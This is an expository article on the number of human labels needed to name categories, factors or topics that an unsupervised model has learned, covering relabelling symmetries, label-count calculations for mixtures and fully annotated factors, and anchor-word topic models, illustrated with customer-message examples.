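# How many human labels it takes to fix the meaning of categories a machine has learned without them

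## What remains undetermined when a system learns categories without labels

In unsupervised learning, a machine learning system finds structure in unlabelled data. It may sort documents into topics, describe images along a few axes such as size and colour, or separate true statements from false ones along some internal direction. The system doesn't name what it finds, so people have to supply the names, usually by labelling some examples. Labelling takes time and money, so many researchers study how few labels are enough.

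Suppose a company runs a program that sorts thousands of customer messages into three groups by the words they contain. Someone who read the messages would recognise complaints, orders and questions, but the program only numbers the groups 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the 1s and 3s would leave the groups unchanged and fit the messages exactly as well. More messages would not settle which number means "complaint", because the program is never told what people call each group.

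The group number here is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers but nobody observes directly. A document's topic and a statement's truth are other examples. Weak supervision means training from easily obtained, indirect or noisy signals instead of a correct human label for each example. One such signal is a rule that labels a message "complaint" whenever it contains the word "refund", which is easy to write but sometimes wrong. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, count any supervision that is incomplete, inexact or inaccurate, while Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, call the term overloaded and reserve it for the narrower practice of combining the outputs of many such rules.

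### Relabelling symmetries

Data can settle a statistical model's parameters only if the model is identifiable, meaning that two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is above zero. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and no number of tosses could distinguish them.

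One such failure is a relabelling symmetry, a change to the names, signs or axes of the latent variables that does not affect how well the model fits the unlabelled data. Four forms are common.

- Permutation of K categories. Three message groups can take the names "complaint", "order" and "question" in 3! = 6 ways. Ten groups can take ten names in 3,628,800 ways.
- Reversal of sign. A model scores each message on one scale, with calm at one end and angry at the other. Multiply every score by −1, flip the model's weights to match, and its predictions stay the same.
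- Permutation with signs. A model has three scales, for anger, urgency and formality. Any of them may come first, and either end of each may be the positive one, which makes 3! × 2³ = 48 versions.
- Rotation of axes. Anger and urgency span a plane, and turning both axes by 30 degrees gives two new axes, each a blend of the two. If the scores form a round cloud, the blended axes fit as well as the originals, and so does every other angle.

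Mathematicians call the first form "label swapping". In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) note that with r hidden classes, at least r! parameter settings produce each distribution of the data. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) points out that with two categories, the likelihood has two peaks, each at a plausible set of parameters. A fitting program reaches one peak or the other depending on where it starts, so complaints may be group 1 in one run and group 2 in the next.

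The other three forms all occur in factor analysis, a statistical method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. It models the measurements as ΛF plus noise, where F holds the factors and Λ holds the "loadings", the weights that connect factors to measurements. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras, 2020) describes the changes that leave the product ΛF the same. Flipping the sign of a factor and of its column of loadings has no effect on the product, and neither does reordering the factors along with their columns. More generally, replacing F by RF and Λ by ΛRᵀ leaves the product unchanged for any rotation matrix R, because RᵀR is the identity. The paper's remedy is to use a standard convention to choose the rotation that ties each measurement mainly to one factor, and then to match the signs and order of the factors across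 thousands of fitted samples. This makes the numbering consistent across samples, but a person still has to look at the loadings to decide what each factor means, for example that factor 2 is urgency.

Rotation is the most serious ambiguity because it leaves infinitely many candidate factors, most of them mixtures that no human word fits. It arises when the factors are Gaussian (normally distributed). For independent Gaussian factors of unit variance, mixed by a rotation U without noise, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the density of the data x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2). This density depends only on the distance from the origin, not on U, so no amount of data can recover U.

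If the factors are not Gaussian, a rotation can be detected. Suppose anger and urgency were independent and each spread evenly between −1 and +1. The messages would then fill a square, and most rotations would visibly tilt it. Only eight rotations and reflections leave the square looking the same, and these are exactly the 2! × 2² ways to reorder the two axes and choose their signs. The axes are therefore determined except for their order and signs. Independent component analysis uses this idea to recover independent, non-Gaussian factors from a linear mixture up to their order, sign and scale, though scale can be fixed by convention. Neural networks mix factors nonlinearly, and ruling out blends of the factors then requires further assumptions besides independence.

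Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) combine these points in one theorem in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*. A generative model consists of a distribution for the latent variables and a function that turns them into observations. A change of the latent variables is undetectable exactly when both the distribution and the function allow it. Restricting either one leaves fewer undetectable changes, so an assumption can replace some labels if it is true.

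### Identifiable up to permutation

A model is identifiable up to permutation when the data determine the latent categories or factors but not which name belongs to which. For the three groups of messages, the data determine the size of each group, its typical words and the probability that a given message belongs to it, but not its name. Allman and colleagues call this "largely enough for practical use", at least for someone fitting the model by maximum likelihood.

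Some categories can be named without human labels. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) observes that one can estimate the weight of the component with the largest variance, but not the weight of "component 3", unless the number 3 has a substantive meaning. Similarly, anyone can work out from the data which group is "the largest group", but not which group is "complaint". Some tasks need no names at all. Xi and Bloem-Reddy count a task as safe if its result is the same under every change that cannot be detected from the data. Dividing the messages among three clerks so that similar ones go to the same desk is safe by this definition, but counting the complaints is not, because the count depends on which group is named "complaint".

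Not every clustering program has reached this position. Allman and colleagues cite an example of Goodman's with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no measurements. The model has 14 parameters, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, even though the space of all possible distributions has 15. A continuum of parameter settings therefore produces the same distribution of data, and naming the classes would not determine which setting is correct. Their positive results also assume that the number of classes is known, but for a pile of customer messages that number is a guess.

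The groups may also be real but the wrong ones. Many methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data rely on what Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, call the cluster assumption, that points in the same cluster tend to share a label. But messages might cluster by product or language instead of by purpose, and anyone who names one of these clusters "complaint" will misfile many messages. Mey and Loog stress that unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when such assumptions fail.

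### Naming, separating and checking

Human labels do three different jobs here, and "how few labels suffice" has a different answer for each.

A naming label attaches a name to structure that the system has already found. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call the process "name transfer": a person feeds in inputs annotated with human concepts and looks for the learned element that matches each one. This takes relatively few labels. Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Sued (2017), in *Semi-supervised learning*, quote a survey by Zhu as saying that an identifiable mixture ideally needs one labelled example per component; the exact minimum for each symmetry takes a short calculation. That is the ideal case, and for their own two-class algorithm Cholaquidis and colleagues require the data to thin out between the classes, every starting label to agree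 with the best possible classifier, and each class to have a labelled example well away from the boundary. A message that is half complaint and half question would therefore be a poor choice for its group's only label.

A separating label rules out a rival meaning. Suppose group 1 may hold either complaints or messages about late deliveries. A hundred complaints about late deliveries fit both meanings, which is called aliasing, but one complaint about a bill might separate them. The number of labels needed depends on how many rival meanings remain. Marconato and colleagues estimate this number for ℓ yes-or-no concepts that vary independently. If each learned element already corresponds to one concept, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ℓ. If the learned code is a scrambled but reversible version of the concepts, it may take up to 2^ℓ examples, since each combination of concept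 values can have an arbitrary code. For ten concepts, that means roughly ten examples in the first case and as many as 1,024 in the second.

Checking labels measure how often the result is wrong. The number needed depends mostly on the error rate that matters, and little on symmetries. If the program misfiles one message in twenty, a random sample of ten will contain no errors about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so finding no errors in ten messages is weak evidence that the program is accurate. Published experiments also use many more labels to check a result than to produce it. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues chose and trained image models with 100 or 1,000 labelled examples, then evaluated them on 10,000 more. *SALUS* (2026) describes a system that looks for wrong answers in benchmarks for turning questions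 into database queries. The system estimates the reliability of its automatic checks from their agreement with one another, without correct labels, but its evaluation used 298 tasks whose labels people had verified by hand.

Some methods that nominally train without labels also use them in other ways. Zhang and colleagues wrote their voting rules after inspecting labelled examples, 250 for a data set of Amazon reviews and 24 for one of contract terms, and used a separate labelled set to decide when to stop training. A count of the labels needed should include both. A good match with annotations also does not fully fix what a category means. Marconato and colleagues discuss concept leakage, in which an element trained to represent an object's shape may also carry information about its position, even when the intended concepts are fully annotated.

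### What counts as one label

An annotation is one judgement on one variable, and a labelled example is an item with at least one annotation. If a clerk marks a message only as a complaint, the message is one labelled example with one annotation. If the clerk also records its language, product, urgency and six other variables, it is still one labelled example but has ten annotations.

Papers mostly report the number of labelled examples, which can differ from the number of annotations. Locatello and colleagues use 100 labelled examples, each ordinarily with a value for every factor that generated the image, so images with d factors need 100d annotations. In their "partial" variant, each example has values for only two factors, which makes 200 annotations. Reporting labels as a percentage of the data set is also misleading, because the percentage depends on how many unlabelled images the set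 contains. One hundred examples are 0.01 per cent of one of their data sets and 0.5 per cent of another.

Annotations also differ in how much information they carry. In a set of car images, the type of object has 183 possible values, so naming the right one can convey up to 7.5 bits (log₂ 183), against at most one bit for a yes or no. Wang and colleagues cover two kinds of annotation that give less than the full answer: "complementary" labels, which name a class the example does not belong to, and "partial" labels, which list several candidates including the right one. If the program is told only that a message is not a complaint, it still has two groups to choose from. Comparing two published counts therefore requires multiplying the number of examples in each by the number of variables judged per example and the number of people who judged each one, and noting how many answers were possible.

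### Anchor words, anchor labels and four families of method

"Anchor" has two senses in this literature. An anchor word is a word that has positive probability in only one topic, and an algorithm can find it from the data. If "chargeback" occurred only in complaints, a program could use it to separate the complaint topic from the others, even if code numbers replaced the words. An anchor label is a direct human label that fixes what a latent category, factor or direction means. In this example, a person who knows the word "chargeback" supplies the anchor label by saying that the topic is complaints.

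Four families of method show how the two kinds of work combine.

- Topic models with anchor words recover the topics of a document collection from word counts, and leave their order, and so their names, open.
- Data programming combines the votes of many labelling functions, which are rules, models or other sources that vote on an example's class or abstain, and estimates how far to trust each one from the pattern of agreement among them.
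- Semi-supervised disentanglement trains a network on many unlabelled observations and a few labelled ones, so that each coordinate of its internal code follows one factor, such as shape or size.
- Few-shot probes are small classifiers, usually linear, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations with a handful of labelled examples, for instance to learn which end of a direction corresponds to "true".

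## Calculating the smallest number of labels that names every category

Assume for now that a program has found the groups, scales or factors people have in mind, and that only the names are missing. The number of labels needed to supply the names can then be calculated. For problems that look similar, it ranges from one to several hundred, mostly because of differences in how people pick the examples and how much the groups overlap.

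### Two categories

Two groups that don't overlap need only one label. If a clerk reads a message from group 1 and marks it a complaint, group 2 must hold the other category. One label is also enough for a scale with an unknown sign, because one clearly angry message shows which end means "angry".

Most groups do overlap, and then a single label can point the wrong way. In 1995 Castelli and Cover calculated how quickly further labels remove this risk, in a setting that Mey and Loog describe. Each message belongs to category 1 with probability η and to category 2 with probability 1−η, and its features x follow a density f₁ or f₂ accordingly. Given unlimited unlabelled messages and an identifiable mixture, a statistician can work out both densities and both shares, but not which density goes with which category. That leaves two hypotheses. A likelihood-ratio test computes how probable the labelled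 examples are under each one and keeps the more probable. After n random labels, and ignoring terms that matter less as n grows, the classifier's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

(2√(η(1−η)) · ∫√(f₁(x)f₂(x)) dx)ⁿ.

The integral measures how much the two densities overlap, from 0 if they never overlap to 1 if they are identical. The factor in front is 1 when the categories are equally common. It falls to 0.6 when they split 90 to 10, because the frequency of each label then helps show which category is which. Each label therefore multiplies the excess error by a constant below 1, so a tenfold reduction takes a fixed number of extra labels. Without such strong assumptions, excess error typically falls as 1/√n, and a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many labels.

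Suppose complaints and other messages are equally common, and their anger scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at +s for complaints and −s for other messages. The overlap integral is then e^(−s²/2), so the bound is e^(−ns²/2). In *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023) analyse a procedure for the same model in many dimensions. It learns the boundary from unlabelled data and uses labels only to choose the boundary's sign. The sign term in their error bound approaches the same e^(−ns²/2) as the amount of unlabelled data grows.

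In one dimension, the chance of choosing the wrong sign is exactly Φ(−s√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When s = 1, the best classifier misclassifies 16 per cent of messages, but six labels bring the chance of a wrong sign below 1 per cent. When s = 2, two labels are enough to reach that threshold. When s = 0.5, the best classifier misclassifies 31 per cent of messages, and reaching the threshold takes 22 labels.

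Once the sign is right, the remaining error depends on the number of unlabelled examples, and even infinitely many labels would not reduce it. Țifrea and colleagues call the procedure "wasteful" for this reason. The labels could instead help to move the boundary. For that purpose, one labelled example is about as useful as 1/s² unlabelled ones, up to constant factors, which is four when s = 0.5. This would make little difference to a company with millions of unlabelled messages, but it might matter to one with a few hundred.

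A simpler rule than the likelihood-ratio test is to count votes. Each labelled message votes for one sign or the other, and the majority wins. If each vote is right with probability q, independently of the others, the number of wrong votes follows a binomial distribution, and the smallest odd number of labels that keeps the chance of a wrong result under 1 per cent is:

- 3 labels at 95 per cent agreement
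- 5 labels at 90 per cent
- 13 labels at 80 per cent
- 31 labels at 70 per cent

A vote can be wrong because the group is impure or because the clerk made a mistake. If a group is 90 per cent complaints and the clerk is right 90 per cent of the time, a vote is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Counting votes also discards information, since a message near the boundary counts as much as a typical one. In the example with s = 1, 84 per cent of votes are right, and a majority vote needs nine labels, while the likelihood-ratio test needs six.

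As agreement approaches 50 per cent, the number of labels needed grows without limit, and Mey and Loog point out that the exponential rate then disappears. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A clerk who has misunderstood what counts as a complaint will repeat the same error, so thirteen labels from that clerk are no better than one.

### Many categories with one annotation per example

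If someone picks which examples to label, K−1 labels are enough to match K names to K groups, so ten groups need nine labels. The person labels one example from each group except the last, which gets the remaining name by elimination. K−2 labels are too few because at least two groups would have no label, and their names could be swapped.

The number of answers needed also depends on the kind of answer. Ten groups can be named in 3,628,800 ways, which amounts to about 21.8 bits of uncertainty. Nine answers, each chosen from a list of the ten names, can remove all of it. With yes-or-no answers, no method can guarantee a full naming in fewer than 22, and asking about one category at a time for each group ("is this a complaint?") may take as many as 45.

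The groups exist before anyone labels anything, so a person can easily pick a message from each one. But each message has to be typical of its group. If 90 per cent of every group belongs to its main category and someone picks one message at random from each of the nine groups, all nine labels will match the main categories only 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹). In *On semi-supervised learning* (2018), for example, the algorithm starts from a small labelled sample, and its results on the Isolet speech data depended strongly on which examples were in that sample.

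Labels drawn at random from the whole collection have a different drawback, which is that they repeat. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after the shopper who wants a full set of the coupons hidden in cereal boxes. If the K categories are equally common and j of them have already turned up, the next label shows a new one with probability (K−j)/K, so the average wait is K/(K−j) labels. Adding up the waits gives

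K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

or K times the K-th harmonic number. That is 5.5 labels for three categories, about 29 for ten and about 519 for a hundred. The last category alone takes K labels on average. Elimination saves that wait and cuts the average for ten categories to about 19. For a 95 per cent chance of success instead of an average, ten categories need 51 random labels, or 31 with elimination.

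Rare categories raise the count much further. If a category makes up a share p of the messages, n random labels all miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ. It appears with probability at least 1−δ once n reaches ln(δ)/ln(1−p), which is close to ln(1/δ)/p for small p. With δ = 5 per cent, a category with a 10 per cent share needs 29 labels, one with a 1 per cent share needs 299, and one with a 0.1 per cent share needs 2,995. Elimination can name one unseen category but not two. If the program has already isolated a category with a 1 per cent share, labelling one message picked from that group replaces the 299 random labels.

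The number of labels needed depends on each category's share of the messages people actually label. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (2026) states that partial labels settle the order of two mixture components provided both classes have a positive probability of appearing among the labelled observations. In its model, the chance that a label is missing depends on the item's features. If clerks skip long messages and most complaints are long, complaints will be rarer among the labels than in the mailbox. Any positive probability is enough with unlimited labels, but with a hundred labels the difference between 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent matters a great deal.

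### Many overlapping categories

*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) allows for more than two categories, overlapping groups, and a mixture model that may be somewhat wrong. The program uses unlabelled data to estimate K components, each with a weight λ_b and a density f_b. The decision region of component b is the set of points x where λ_b f_b(x) is larger than the same product for any other component. The labels are then needed only to find the permutation π that assigns each category to a region.

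They compare two ways to match categories to components. Maximum likelihood picks the permutation π with the highest average of log(λ_π(Y) f_π(Y)(X)) over the labelled examples, where X is an example's features and Y its label. This amounts to pairing categories with components so that the total score is highest. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the best pairing in about K³ steps, without trying all K! permutations. Majority vote gives each region the most common category among the labelled examples inside it, and fails if a region has no single most common category.

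How many labels majority vote needs depends on a gap, Δ. In each region, subtract the share of the most common wrong category from the share of the right one; Δ is the smallest of these differences. If every region is 55 per cent one category and 5 per cent each of nine others, Δ is 0.5. (Maximum likelihood has its own gap, the difference in expected log-likelihood between the right permutation and the best wrong one.) When all K regions are equally probable and Δ is positive, majority vote finds the right permutation with probability at least 1−δ if

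n ≥ K log(K/δ) × (1 + 18/Δ²).

For K = 10, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, this is 10 × ln(200) × 73, or about 3,900 labels. But if every region has the mix of 55 and 5 per cent just described, a direct calculation shows that roughly 200 random labels are enough for the same 95 per cent confidence.

The difference comes from the proof, which has to cover every possible mix with the same gap and takes several shortcuts. It requires every category's share in every region to fall within Δ/3 of its expected value, a margin the paper calls arbitrary. Any margin below Δ/2 would do, and one close to Δ/2 would cut the labels per region by more than half. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same bound for a 5 per cent share as for a 50 per cent share, although the smaller share fluctuates much less. It then adds up the failure probabilities for all 100 pairs of region and category as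 if no two failures happened together. The result is about 150 labels in each region, or 1,500 in all if they spread evenly. Allowing for uneven random draws doubles this to about 3,000, and simplifying the formula adds the rest.

The formula is a poor guide to how many labels to collect, but it shows how the number grows. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of labels. With a fixed gap, the number grows as K log K, as in the coupon collector's problem, so overlap and a slightly wrong model change the multiplier but not the growth rate. The abstract gives the result as Ω(K log K), the usual notation for a lower bound, but the theorems show that this many random labels are sufficient, not that they are necessary. For pure groups, K−1 chosen labels are enough.

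Dan and colleagues needed far fewer labels in their experiments than the bound suggests. They simulated mixtures of 2, 4, 9 and 16 components in 2 and 10 dimensions, with varying amounts of overlap, and drew 99 labelled examples from each. They applied both estimators to the first 3, 6, 9 and so on of these examples, and repeated this 50 times to see how often each estimator found the right permutation. Some runs used the true mixture, while others used a version with shifted component means and halved or doubled variances, to imitate a model learned imperfectly. They also tested the estimators on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one density estimate for each digit and one label in ten deliberately wrong.

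Maximum likelihood found the right permutation almost every time with fewer than 20 labels on the simulated data and fewer than 40 on MNIST. With sixteen components, the hardest case, only maximum likelihood succeeded more than half the time. The MNIST result leaves little room for improvement, because it takes about 31 random labels to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least nine of ten equally common digits. The MNIST experiment tests only naming, because the researchers built the ten groups to match the ten digits.

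In a separate simulation with two bell curves close together, majority vote needed about four times as many labels as maximum likelihood. Much of the difference arises because majority vote counts each region separately and needs a correct majority in both, although with two categories a vote in one region is also evidence about the other. Combining the votes from both regions into a single count would reduce the ratio to about π/2, or 1.6, close to the nine labels against six in the earlier example.

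### Fully annotated examples

A message can also vary along several yes-or-no factors, such as whether it is angry, urgent or formal. If a clerk labels all k factors on each message, very few messages are needed to name every factor. The count below is our own derivation, not a published theorem.

Suppose the program has learned k binary coordinates, each of which tracks one human factor without error, but in an unknown order and with unknown signs. A clerk fully annotates three messages on four factors:

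| | Angry | Urgent | Formal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Message B | yes | yes | no | no |
| Message C | yes | no | yes | no |

Suppose one of the coordinates has the values 0, 0, 1 on messages A, B and C. The "urgent" column is "yes, yes, no", the exact opposite, and no column is "no, no, yes". The coordinate therefore measures urgency with the sign reversed. The same comparison identifies the other three coordinates, including the one for anger, which has the same value on all three messages.

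This works because no two columns in the table are equal or opposite. If two were, the factors could trade places, with a change of sign where necessary, and still fit every annotation. So the labels fix all names and signs exactly when every pair of columns differs in this sense. With n messages there are 2ⁿ possible columns, and grouping each with its opposite leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ usable ones. The k factors need one each, so k can be at most 2ⁿ⁻¹, which gives

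n ≥ 1 + log₂ k, rounded up.

Four factors need three messages, ten need five and a hundred need eight. Five messages are enough to choose among the 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, ways of naming ten factors, though labeling each message for all ten factors takes 50 annotations. The collection must also contain messages with the required combinations. If every angry message is urgent and every calm one is not, the columns for anger and urgency will be identical whichever messages the clerk picks.

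With random messages, two columns may match by accident. If the factors are independent and each is "yes" half the time, a given pair of columns is equal or opposite with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. There are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them match is at most k(k−1)/2 × 2¹⁻ⁿ. This stays below δ if

n ≥ 1 + log₂(k(k−1)/(2δ)).

For ten factors and δ = 0.05, that is 11 messages, about twice as many as when the messages are chosen. Rare factors require more messages, because two columns that are nearly all "no" are often identical. If each of the ten factors is present in only 10 per cent of messages, the number rises to 35 by the same calculation. Correlated factors also require more. If two factors agree on 95 per cent of messages, it takes 59 random messages to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing them differ at least once.

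These minimum counts assume that the labels and coordinates contain no errors, and any errors raise the counts. Even if the order of the factors is already certain, keeping the total chance of a mistake under 1 per cent with 80 per cent agreement takes 21 fully annotated messages for ten signs, compared with 13 for one. The increase is modest because each message provides evidence about all ten signs.

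The number of labels needed also grows slowly when the factors are measured on a continuous scale. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that a sufficient number of labelled examples for matching d learned variables to d concepts depends on d only through log(d/δ). This number also grows with the variance of the noise and the complexity of the curve that links each variable to its concept. In their experiments on ten factors, the quality of the learned representation affected the number of labels far more than the logarithmic term did. With a good representation, 10 to 20 examples were nearly enough, while a poor one required about 1,000.

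### When the groups are not the categories

Every count so far fails if the learned groups do not match the human categories. In the mildest case, the program splits a category in two. If it finds twelve groups for ten categories, names can repeat, so elimination no longer works in general and each group needs its own label.

Labels that only name the categories cannot correct misplaced boundaries between them. Dan and colleagues prove that, once every category has the right name, the classifier's error is at most the lowest achievable error plus two terms. The first shrinks with more unlabelled data. The second is proportional to the distance between the mixture the program converges to and the true mixture, and neither labelled nor unlabelled data reduces it.

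In the worst case, the groups are unrelated to the categories. Suppose the program has sorted customer messages by product into three groups of equal size, and each group is 60 per cent questions, 30 per cent complaints and 10 per cent orders. With enough labels, a majority vote would show the problem, because "question" would be the most common label in all three groups. Maximum likelihood would still give the groups three different names, because it is restricted to one-to-one assignments.

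With the minimum number of labels, the clerk is even less likely to notice a problem. Three groups need only two labels, one from each of two groups, and here two randomly picked messages have different labels 54 per cent of the time. When they do, the clerk would give the third group the remaining name and see nothing wrong. Exactly a third of the messages would be filed correctly, whichever group got which name, whereas calling every message a question would have got 60 per cent right.

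## Topic models: fixing topics with anchor words

A few human labels are enough to name the groups a program has found only if those groups are the right ones. For collections of documents, a condition on the vocabulary can guarantee that the program finds the right groups without any human labels.

A topic model treats each document as a blend of topics, and each topic as a list of words with their probabilities. If a message is 75 per cent complaint and 25 per cent question, about three quarters of its words come from the complaint topic and the rest from the question topic. Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, write this as a product of matrices, U = CW. Each column of U holds the expected word frequencies of one document, each column of C holds the word probabilities of one topic, and each column of W holds the topic weights of one document. The program has to estimate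 both C and W from word counts, which approximate U.

As with other mixtures, the data leave the order of the topics open, and more than one set of topics can also fit the data. Suppose a company counts only the words "refund" and "price". "Refund" makes up 60 per cent of the complaint topic and 20 per cent of the order topic, and every message is between 25 and 75 per cent complaint. The share of "refund" in a message then ranges from 30 to 50 per cent. Any two topics can produce all these messages if "refund" makes up at least 50 per cent of one and at most 30 per cent of the other, so shares of 50 and 30 or 100 and 0 fit as well as 60 and 20. Naming labels can settle the order of the topics but do not help to choose among these pairs, because people would call the topic with more refunds "complaint" in every case. Chen and colleagues describe the general case geometrically. Each document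 is a point, and any shape with K corners that encloses all the points gives a possible set of K topics.

### One anchor word per topic

The usual remedy is to assume that every topic has an anchor word, one that occurs in no other topic. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012) calls this assumption separability and requires each anchor word to have a probability of at least some p > 0 in its own topic. For news articles, *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (Ke, Ji and colleagues, 2024) suggests "gunshot" as an anchor word for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance.

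The topic weights must also vary enough between documents. *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* (Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp, 2019) requires W to have rank K, meaning no topic's weights are a fixed combination of the others'. If every message contained exactly twice as much of the order topic as of the question topic, no program could separate the two.

The following example shows how the algorithm of Arora and colleagues uses anchor words. Suppose the company counts six words, and the true topics have these word probabilities, in per cent:

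| | Complaints | Orders | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| chargeback | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| quantity | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| compatible | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| refund | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| delivery | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| price | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The first three words are anchors. Each topic supplies a third of all words. If one word in a message comes from a given topic, another word in the same message comes from that topic 80 per cent of the time and from each of the other two topics 10 per cent of the time.

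The program receives none of this information. It counts how often each pair of words occurs in the same message, then divides each row of counts by the row's total. With enough messages, it obtains the table below. Each entry gives the probability, in per cent, that a second word from a message is the column's word when the first is the row's word.

| First word | chargeback | quantity | compatible | refund | delivery | price |
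|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chargeback | 16 | 4 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| quantity | 2 | 32 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 36 |
| compatible | 2 | 4 | 16 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| refund | 12.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 43 | 20 | 15 |
| delivery | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 20 | 26.7 |
| price | 2 | 18 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 36 |

Only one topic produces each anchor word, so an anchor's row shows which words appear alongside that topic. Every other word comes from a mixture of topics, and its row is the same mixture of the anchor rows. So if each row is a point in six-dimensional space, the anchors are the corners of a triangle, and the other words lie inside it or on its edges.

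To find the corners, the algorithm first picks the point farthest from the origin, which is "chargeback", at a distance of 0.57 when the entries are proportions. It then picks the point farthest from the line through the origin and "chargeback", which is "quantity", at 0.48. The third corner is the point farthest from the plane through the origin and those two points. This is "compatible", at 0.25, twice as far as "price", the next candidate. Real data has noisy rows, so the algorithm then goes through the corners again and replaces each one with the point farthest from the span of the others.

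The algorithm then expresses the remaining rows as mixtures of the anchor rows. The row for "refund" is 75 per cent the "chargeback" row and 25 per cent the "compatible" row. Its entry in the "refund" column, for example, is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 22 = 43. So three quarters of the uses of "refund" come from the topic that "chargeback" anchors. For noisy rows, the algorithm looks for the closest mixture.

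The last step uses Bayes' rule to turn the probability of a topic given a word into the probability of a word given a topic. "Chargeback", "refund" and "delivery" make up 1/15, 4/15 and 3/15 of all words. The first topic accounts for all uses of "chargeback", three quarters of "refund" and a third of "delivery", or 1/15, 3/15 and 1/15 of all words. Dividing each of these by their sum gives 20, 60 and 20 per cent, which matches the original complaint topic.

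None of these steps uses a human label, so one anchor word per topic fixes everything except the order of the topics. People then name the K topics by reading their words, and K−1 names are enough if the list of names is known in advance. A topic's anchor word can be a better guide to its name than its most common word. For example, "price" has a probability of 40 per cent in both the orders topic and the questions topic, but "compatible" occurs only in the questions topic.

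Each topic needs only one name, however many documents there are. Ke and colleagues identified 11 topics in 83,331 statistics papers, and used the estimated anchor words to choose the number of topics, interpret them and label them. A language model could propose names from the same words, but a name that fits a topic's leading words may still be wrong for many of the documents.

The algorithm of Arora and colleagues needs the number of topics in advance. Bing and colleagues found it generally fast and accurate when that number was right, but very sensitive to errors in it. Their own method estimates the number from the data, but requires a further assumption that limits how closely the weights of any two topics can vary together.

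### How much the anchor words matter

Arora and colleagues tested the importance of anchor words in 2012. They fitted 100 topics to New York Times articles and to abstracts from a machine learning conference, then generated artificial documents from the fitted topics so that they knew the true topics. These topics were not guaranteed to have anchor words. Even with the exact co-occurrence probabilities, which are equivalent to unlimited data, the recovered topics contained errors.

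They then added an artificial anchor word to each topic, as probable as the topic's most common word. With unlimited data, the error fell to zero for an older version of the algorithm, which inverts a matrix, and almost to zero for two newer versions. The small error that remained was there because the researchers did not run the optimisation to perfect accuracy. To measure the error, they matched each recovered topic to a true one by computer, so the experiment tested the structure of the topics and not their naming.

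Real anchor words are usually much rarer than these artificial ones, so they require more documents. In an earlier theorem by three of the same researchers, the number of documents that guarantees a given accuracy includes a term proportional to 1/p⁶, where p is the minimum anchor probability. Halving p multiplies that term by 64. This is a worst-case bound, so the real requirement may be far lower, and the extra documents don't need labels.

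The older version also did badly with realistic amounts of data. The newer versions did well on large collections, but on smaller sets of artificial news articles they had higher error than Gibbs sampling, a standard method that repeatedly reassigns words to topics at random.

### When a topic has no anchor word

If a topic has no anchor word, the algorithm still picks the most extreme word it can find. If a quarter of the uses of "compatible" came from orders, the algorithm would still pick "compatible" third, but it would treat a blend of three quarters questions and one quarter orders as a pure topic. It would then assign two thirds of the uses of "price" to this topic, although only half come from questions. A reader would probably still name the topic "questions", and the name would not reveal the mistake.

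The errors can be larger in real collections. Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016), in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, looked for five topics in a set of news articles. An anchor-word algorithm chose "predicts", "slipping", "cleansing", "strangled" and "tenday" as anchors. Two of its topics were about the Lewinsky scandal and none was about a school shooting in Jonesboro, Arkansas, so no choice of names for the topics could have corrected the result. Their method, which needs no anchor words, found the scandal, the shooting, a strike at General Motors, a space shuttle mission and the basketball finals.

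Huang and colleagues start from the same table of co-occurrences. They choose the factorisation of the table whose topic-by-topic correlation matrix has the smallest determinant, which in effect pushes the topics as far apart as possible. They prove that this recovers the true topics, up to their order, if the words are "sufficiently scattered".

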